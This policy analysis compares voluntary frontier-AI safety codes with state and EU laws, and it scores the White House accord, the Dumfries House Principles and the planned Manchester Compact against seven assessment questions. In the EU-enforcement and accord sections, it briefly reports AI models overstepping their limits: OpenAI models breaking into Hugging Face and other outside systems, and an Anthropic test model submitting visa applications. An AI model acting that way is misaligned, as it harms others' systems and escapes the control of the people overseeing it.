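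The fine of one million dollars is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face it, so it adds little to *L*, the loss that follows a breach in the compliance condition from earlier. The law may have a greater effect on *p*, the chance that somebody notices a breach, because it protects employees who speak up. A court finding that a developer lied about its safety work could also cost the developer far more in lost business than the fine.

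New York and Illinois then built on the California text.

| Law | What it kept | What it added | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published safety frameworks | A duty to follow the framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and fines | Minimum safety standards and outside audits |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | California's framework and transparency reports | Incident reports within 72 hours and an oversight office that can make rules | Outside audits and whistleblower protections |
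| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same core duties | Yearly outside audits from 2028 and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | A common limit on acceptable risk |

The overlap is deliberate, because New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York's new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can write detailed rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, so it could eventually fill some of the gaps. But the final act omits the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts and sets lower fines, according to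 MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

Illinois revived the audit requirement that California had abandoned. From January 2028, two years earlier than California's draft had proposed, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315*. OpenAI endorsed the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the three laws together as, in effect, a national standard, because federal legislation was unlikely soon.

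These audits, like Responsible Care's, will be only as demanding as the rules they check. A state could reduce this problem by setting a minimum for a few choices, such as how long outside testers have with each model, and letting the developer decide the rest.

The laws could also miss dangerous models because they define frontier models by computing power. According to the California committee's analysis, more efficient training could lower the computing power needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

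### The EU's code and the law behind it

The EU instead set broad duties in law and left the detail to a Code of Practice. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce serious dangers, report incidents and protect the models against theft. Independent experts drafted the Code with contributions from companies, academics and campaigners. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

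Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers did not sign either.

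A signatory can use the code to show that it meets the Act. The Commission also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. A company that doesn't sign must explain how its own methods meet the Act, and it can expect more questions.

However, signing the code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Only formal European technical standards do that, and they were not ready when the code appeared. A signatory that follows the code carelessly can still break the law.

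This arrangement solves a problem that the American laws don't. A company can't escape the duty by refusing to sign or by writing a weak framework, because the Commission can judge its conduct against the Act. The code can also change faster than the Act. But companies that help write a code have a strong reason to weaken it if they know a regulator will use it.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, says the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, and fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, 3 per cent is €300 million, which is hundreds of times the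 maximum penalty for a single violation in California.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected companies to have either signed the code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. The office asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions. It also opened channels for whistleblower reports and for complaints from the public and from companies that build products on other developers' models.

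In October, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. According to the report, a developer must assign four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the system works. The report's detailed checklist for assigning these roles turns a general commitment into something an inspector can check, as the code does for the Act's general duties.

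This is steady progress, but the enforcement made public by early December consisted of questions and guidance, with no known fine. Limited capacity may be part of the reason. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers began. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was facing criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

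It is therefore too early to say how much the Act strengthens the code. Companies may already be changing their conduct because they expect inspections, just as some governments changed theirs when FATF threatened to list them. Those changes would not last if no inspections followed.

### Do voluntary codes delay laws?

The histories so far are of codes that became law. They can't show how often a code prevents a law, because a law that was never passed leaves much less evidence.

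An industry might want a voluntary code because it could make a strict law less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would cost companies 100 and has a 40 per cent chance of passing, so its expected cost is 40. If a voluntary code costs them 20 and lowers that chance to 10 per cent, their total expected cost falls to 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 30, so they adopt the code.

Whether the public gains depends on how well the code works. If the law would prevent harm worth 50, then without the code the expected benefit is 0.4 × 50 = 20. If the code prevents harm worth *v* whenever there is no law, the expected benefit with the code is

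0.9*v* + 0.1 × 50

This is more than 20 only if *v* is above about 16.7, so in this example the code has to achieve at least a third of what the law would. A code that achieves a fifth would leave the public worse off, even though it changed companies' conduct.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary action weakens demand for laws. They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often call for environmental rules. Learning that companies had adopted fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to want stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

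The sponsor of an AI code has good reason to want every developer to sign, but a complete list of signatories also does the most to reassure people who might otherwise demand a law. The experiments measured people's responses to descriptions of environmental programmes, not the passage of real laws, and the effect might disappear after a serious accident or a well-known breach.

**Soft law against hard law.** A government that dislikes a binding rule can also promote a non-binding code elsewhere, then cite it to change how people interpret the rule. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, argue that binding and non-binding rules work well together when powerful states broadly agree, but that states with conflicting interests use one to undermine the other.

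One of their examples is the Codex Alimentarius, a set of voluntary international food standards. In 1995, a World Trade Organization agreement made the standards a benchmark for judging whether a country's food rules restricted trade unfairly. Negotiations over the standards became more political. That year, governments voted only 33 to 29 to approve a standard on growth hormones in beef, which the United States wanted and the EU opposed. The link to binding law made the standards more powerful, but also made governments less willing to agree on them.

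The same could happen with AI codes. An American company might argue that following a voluntary American text should satisfy European regulators, or that a mild international code shows that the EU's requirements are excessive. Governments might also fight harder over a code's wording if they expected a court to use it.

SB 53 contains a useful defence against this. California may let developers follow a federal law or guidance document instead of the state's rules on reporting incidents, but only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. The state must withdraw this permission if the federal standard no longer meets that test. A developer that chooses the federal text and then fails to meet it breaks California law. Non-binding federal guidance can therefore become binding on a company that opts into it, but cannot lower the standard.

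Events in the Senate on 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, offer a small test of the claim that codes delay laws. Democratic Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board with power to set enforceable standards. The bill would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a vote if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it by objecting.

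Some of the day's events fit the claim. When asked about legislation, Speaker Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles and did not commit to a bill. But Cruz gave other reasons for objecting. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted federal rules to deal with the differing state laws.

The timing also suggests that the accord was not the main cause of the deadlock. On 11 September, senators were already disagreeing about how far a law should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Later that month, the Senate blocked a separate bill on an emergency shutdown for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). On the morning of the accord, before its release, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold,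 2026) described the talks as stalled. The accord may have made it easier for Congress to keep waiting, but it did not start the deadlock. According to the accord's own text, turning its steps into law may make sense over time.

Besides the danger of delay, the state laws suggest that voluntary practice can limit what lawmakers think is reasonable to require. California's ambitious 2024 bill failed, and the law that passed a year later stayed close to what leading developers were already doing, which may also have made it easier to pass. The limit can move, however, since the Illinois legislature added audits within a year.

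### Writing a code that can become law

Sponsors can make hardening easier, and delay less attractive, through choices they make when they write a code.

**Checkable terms.** A legislature can copy a ban on free samples almost word for word, but it would have to rewrite a request for "appropriate measures" because the phrase is too vague to check. The French fines failed for this reason. A code should therefore put its firm duties and its broader aims in separate clauses, so that lawmakers can adopt the duties alone.

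Signatories should record their test results, test dates and reasons for release decisions in a common format. Lawmakers can then see which duties companies already meet, what those duties cost and who is falling behind. If several developers have already carried out a duty, the records also make it harder to argue that the duty is impossible.

A code should have an expiry date. Without one, a weak code can stay in place for years and serve as a reason to delay legislation. An expiry date two or three years out pushes the sponsor to renew the code, improve it or replace it with a law. The code could still lapse with nothing to follow it, so the duty to keep existing records and safeguards should continue during any gap.

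The sponsor should state which result will trigger legislation and who will measure it. The EU did this with carbon dioxide from new cars. In 1998, European carmakers promised to cut average emissions from about 186 grams per kilometre to 140 by 2008, and the Commission warned that it would propose a law if they failed. Yearly figures showed them falling behind, and the 2008 average was about 154. In 2009, the EU adopted binding limits with fines, requiring an average of 130 by 2015. The official average in 2015 was about 120.

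The trigger worked, but it took eleven years to get from the promise to the law. Part of the later improvement was also unreal, because cars emitted far more on the road than in the official tests. AI developers release new models much faster than carmakers do, so a review after one year would be more suitable than one after ten. A clause might read:

> This code expires on 31 December 2028. By 30 June 2028, an independent assessor will publish the share of major models that signatories tested before release. If that share is below 95 per cent, the sponsoring governments will introduce bills within 90 days to make Articles 2 to 5 binding.

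A government can promise to introduce a bill, but it usually can't promise that the legislature will pass it. Its threat to impose binding rules is more believable if a law already gives it the power to do so. The AI Act gave the Commission power to write common rules if the Code of Practice was not ready by August 2025 or proved inadequate. Companies negotiating the code therefore knew that the Commission could still impose rules if they blocked it.

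## Auditing the newest codes

Three codes on frontier AI are too new for anyone to measure their effects. The White House accord dates from 29 September 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles from December 2026. The "Manchester Compact" is a British plan for 2027 and has no agreed text yet. An assessor can still examine each one's design, using its wording and the public record.

### Seven questions for an assessor

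1. Does the code require costly change? Compare each duty with what signatories already did or already had to do by law. The answer is yes if keeping the code would make several of them delay a product or spend money they would otherwise have kept.
2. Are the acts dated? The answer is yes if every main duty names an act and a day by which the signatory must finish it.
3. Can an outsider check them? Somebody the signatory doesn't control must be able to see the evidence, and the public must learn the result.
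4. Are all the important developers in? Start from a list of companies that train frontier models, not from the list of signatories.
5. Does a signatory lose anything by failing? Look for a stated consequence, such as the end of a contract, and for somebody with the power to impose it.
6. Is the text protected from its signatories? They should need an outsider's consent to weaken it, or at least have to give public notice first.
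7. Does the code lead to law? The answer is yes if an existing law gives it force, or if the sponsor has named a date or result that will trigger a bill.

The answer is "partly" when a code passes for only some duties or developers. If the text doesn't cover a point, the answer is "no", because nobody has promised anything about it. The assessor should note the clause behind each answer so others can dispute it.

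These questions don't cover whether a code requires the right things. A code could get a yes on all seven and still require every developer to run a useless test, so the assessor also needs advice from someone who understands the tests.

### The four commitments in the White House accord

Trump published the accord as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI, but it is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments as layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

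The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines, and the table shows them beside the four commitments.

| Commitment | What it involves | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from hacking into systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
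| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

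The accord addresses a real weakness, since most of the companies Stelling and colleagues scored had no role for internal auditors.

But four of the signatories had already promised something similar in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Illinois will also require outside audits from January 2028, so for large developers the accord mainly brings that duty forward by about a year. The accord may require more of Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code.

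Fixing the problems that auditors find could be expensive, particularly if it delays a release, but Mascellino's summary includes no rule that a company must fix them before releasing the model.

An internal team also needs executives who listen to it. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The board committee could help because it would hear directly from the staff who raise such warnings.

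Most of the deadlines are for preparatory steps. The companies had 28 days from the meeting to hire an auditor, which is enough time to sign a contract but not to examine much. A company could hire one on 31 December and wait years for the first report without missing a deadline. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is also no date for putting the safeguards fully into practice. The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", which nobody has defined.

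Accounts differ on whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), Semafor, which first reported the deadlines, called the accord nonbinding but thought the meeting added "heft" to it. Faisal reports that the White House described the measures as commitments the companies "will aim" to meet. "Nonbinding" is more accurate because the accord created no new legal requirements.

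None of the deadlines had arrived by 6 December, when Stan described them. In early January, an assessor could ask each company who its auditor is, which models the auditor will examine, whether those include unreleased ones, and who will read the report. A company that only names its auditor has met the deadline but hasn't shown that the audit will be any good. Some companies can also meet part of the schedule with what they already have. OpenAI, for example, has had a board safety committee since 2024.

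**Who can see the results.** The external auditor is the accord's best feature, because an auditor could examine test records that outsiders never see. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the findings, so the public may learn only that an audit took place.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the other executives agreed to the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Both companies develop their own models. No Chinese developer signed either.

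### What happens if a company misses a deadline

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it specifies no penalty, and LaCasse reports that the consequences of missing the new deadlines are still unknown.

The task force has been stricter about incidents. In October, its leaders told AI companies that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force has not said it would object as strongly if a company failed to hire an auditor, though a company might expect it to.

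The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is one of the task force's leaders (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A developer that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would take a legal risk, as with false claims to follow a privacy code, but one that admitted it hadn't hired an auditor would probably be safe. The accord may therefore discourage lying about compliance more than it discourages failing to comply.

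**Who can change the text.** Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports that Stan describes. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and administration officials helped to shape it. Companies know what is practical, so their involvement isn't necessarily a fault. But each company writes its own minimum standards for the controls, and Mascellino's summary includes no procedure for amending the accord. The December meeting made the accord more precise, but the same people could just as easily meet again and postpone its dates.

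**Whether it leads to law.** The accord mentions possible future laws but sets no condition for them. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027, twelve days after the accord's last deadline, so the task force will have time to see which companies kept their promises and could use the results to propose a law. However, it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, and Trump opposes federal legislation. The new Congress, which Democrats will lead, may be more interested in legislating.

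### Supporters and critics of the accord

Some supporters see the accord as an achievement in itself. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start".

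Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

Wheeler's objection is hard to answer under the current accord, because a company that chooses the auditor, the standards and the models to examine can arrange an easy audit. But supporters can reasonably reply that outside audits and board oversight are more useful than another promise to behave responsibly, and that a later text could fix the scope. Even if Pascal is right about what would ultimately be enough, the audits can still have some value in the meantime.

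The single change that would add most is a date for publishing the first audits. A clause might read:

> By 30 June 2027, each company will publish its auditor's conclusions on every major model it has released since 1 January, including any problems it has not fixed.

A fine would be a stronger incentive, but companies and the White House would be much less likely to accept one. Published conclusions could also have consequences even if the accord specified none. Customers could choose another developer, insurers could raise their prices, and state regulators could compare the conclusions with what the company had told them. Even if none of them reacted, the clause would give legislators better evidence than they have now.

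### The Dumfries House Principles

The ten Dumfries House Principles are much broader. According to LaCasse, developers promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. Other principles concern prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. The Ditchley Foundation drafted the principles, and the negotiations took about two months.

LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. The list doesn't include Meta or xAI, but it may be incomplete. The foundation names no signatories, so an assessor should ask each company whether it has signed.

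How much it would cost developers to keep humans in control depends on what "in control" means. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who welcomed the principles, wants AI to be a tool and not a "fully autonomous" entity that people might lose control of. Yet developers are competing to sell increasingly autonomous AI. On the day of the White House accord, Basu reports, OpenAI launched products designed to be more persistent and independent. Ruling out such products would cost developers a lot of business, but requiring only an off switch would cost them very little.

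LaCasse mentions no deadlines, outside checks or penalties, and describes the principles' binding status as unclear. This is partly deliberate, since the foundation did not want to prescribe a regulatory system. King Charles III said the talks had included "robust debate" and some disagreement, which suggests that the participants cared about the wording, though they may only have wanted to make sure it didn't restrict them.

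Such principles can still be useful if somebody later turns them into duties. The best single addition would be a duty with a start date under the principle of human control. For example, the code could require each signatory that releases an AI agent after 1 July 2027 to first show an outside tester that its staff can stop the agent in the middle of a task, and to publish how long stopping it took. This would cover only a small part of what human control means, and an agent might behave differently outside the test, but the public could see which companies had complied.

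### What the Manchester Compact would need

On 30 November 2026, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and plans to use the role to seek a Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

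The G20 is a better place than the G7 to recruit the countries that matter, because it includes both the United States and China. But having both also makes agreement harder. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The G20 has also recently focused on AI's economic benefits. A text issued in North Carolina in September 2026 opens with AI's promise for productivity, industry and small businesses (G20 Research Group, *The AI Prosperity Compact*, 2026).

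A code between states has requirements that a code between companies doesn't. A company can order its own staff to run a test, but a government that promises the same test needs the legal power to make developers in its country run it. Several G20 governments would need new laws to do that. A state may also develop models in secret for its armed forces or intelligence agencies, so the code would have to specify whether it covers them.

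Companies and governments differ most in how easily others can check whether they comply. Companies in the same country share a government that can demand documents, protect whistleblowers and send inspectors. Governments have no such authority over them, so they can inspect one another only if they agree to it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two governments promise to stop their developers from training a dangerous model. If both keep the promise, each gains 10. A government that keeps it alone loses 30, because its rival gets far ahead. A government that breaks it alone gains only 5, because it also bears some of the danger from its own model. If both break it, neither gains anything. Let *q* be the chance that the other government complies. Complying is then better than cheating if

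10*q* − 30(1 − *q*) > 5*q*

This is true only when *q* is above about 86 per cent, so each government needs to be very confident that the other will comply, even though both would prefer that everyone did.

Now suppose that a government thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to comply. That isn't enough, so it cheats. But if inspectors who would catch a cheat 80 per cent of the time, and never accuse an honest state, visit the rival and find nothing, the chance that the rival is complying rises to

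0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.88

The government now keeps its promise. If the inspectors could catch only half of all cheats, a clean result would raise its confidence that the other government was complying to just 75 per cent, and it would still cheat. Weak inspections could therefore have no effect on conduct. If cheating alone were worth more than 10, the code would also need a penalty, because each government would cheat even if it were certain that the other was complying.

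Inspectors could check computing power more easily than human oversight, which is difficult to see from outside. Training the largest models takes many specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Governments could declare their largest data centres, and inspectors could count the chips and examine records of how the operators used them. These checks would be less reliable if developers learned to train dangerous models with much less computing power. Inspectors would also have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one for customers, without copying trade secrets or military information.

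The more a code requires, the better the inspections need to be. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances in AI while keeping access to current, safe applications. A government that broke such an agreement could gain a decisive lead, so each government would want very strong evidence that the others were complying. The Manchester Compact appears far less ambitious, so it could start with simpler checks.

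Reporting incidents across borders would be a good first duty. If a model developed in one country broke into a hospital's computers in another, the developer's government would have to inform the hospital's government within a few days. The hospital might discover the attack anyway, which would expose a government that stayed silent. This check wouldn't work for incidents that nobody outside the developer noticed, but it needs no inspectors and reveals few secrets.

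A right for participating governments to inspect one another's largest AI data centres would add more to the British plan than any other change. The United States and China would probably refuse at first. Britain could begin with governments that volunteer and use their visits to work out how to protect secrets, but this would do little to reassure the American and Chinese governments about each other.

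The compact could also affect legislation in Britain. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter. That could give the bill a stronger basis, but it could also delay the bill until the G20 talks end. Fixing a date for introducing the bill, regardless of the talks, would avoid that delay.

### The answers side by side

The answers for the Manchester Compact refer to the British plan, and could change once governments negotiate a text.

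| Question | White House accord | Dumfries House Principles | Manchester Compact, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it require costly change? | Partly | No | Partly |
| Are the acts dated? | Partly | No | No |
| Can an outsider check them? | Partly | No | Partly |
| Are all the important developers in? | Partly | Partly | No |
| Does a signatory lose anything by failing? | No | No | No |
| Is the text protected from its signatories? | No | No | No |
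| Does it lead to law? | Partly | No | Partly |

Turning these answers into a score would be misleading. With two points for a yes and one for a partly, the accord would get five points out of 14, the Manchester Compact three and the Dumfries House Principles one. The Compact, a plan with no text and no signatories, would then look more than half as good as an accord that six developers have signed.

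Adding the answers also lets a yes to one question make up for a no to another, which is often a mistake. A heavy penalty, for example, has little effect if nobody can detect a breach. A code that required every developer to publish a yearly statement of its values could earn a yes on every question except the first. It would score 12 points out of 14 but might not change what developers do.

Publishing a total score would also encourage sponsors to make the easiest improvements first. Adding a date for a meeting would raise the score as much as persuading Microsoft to join, and would probably take much less work.
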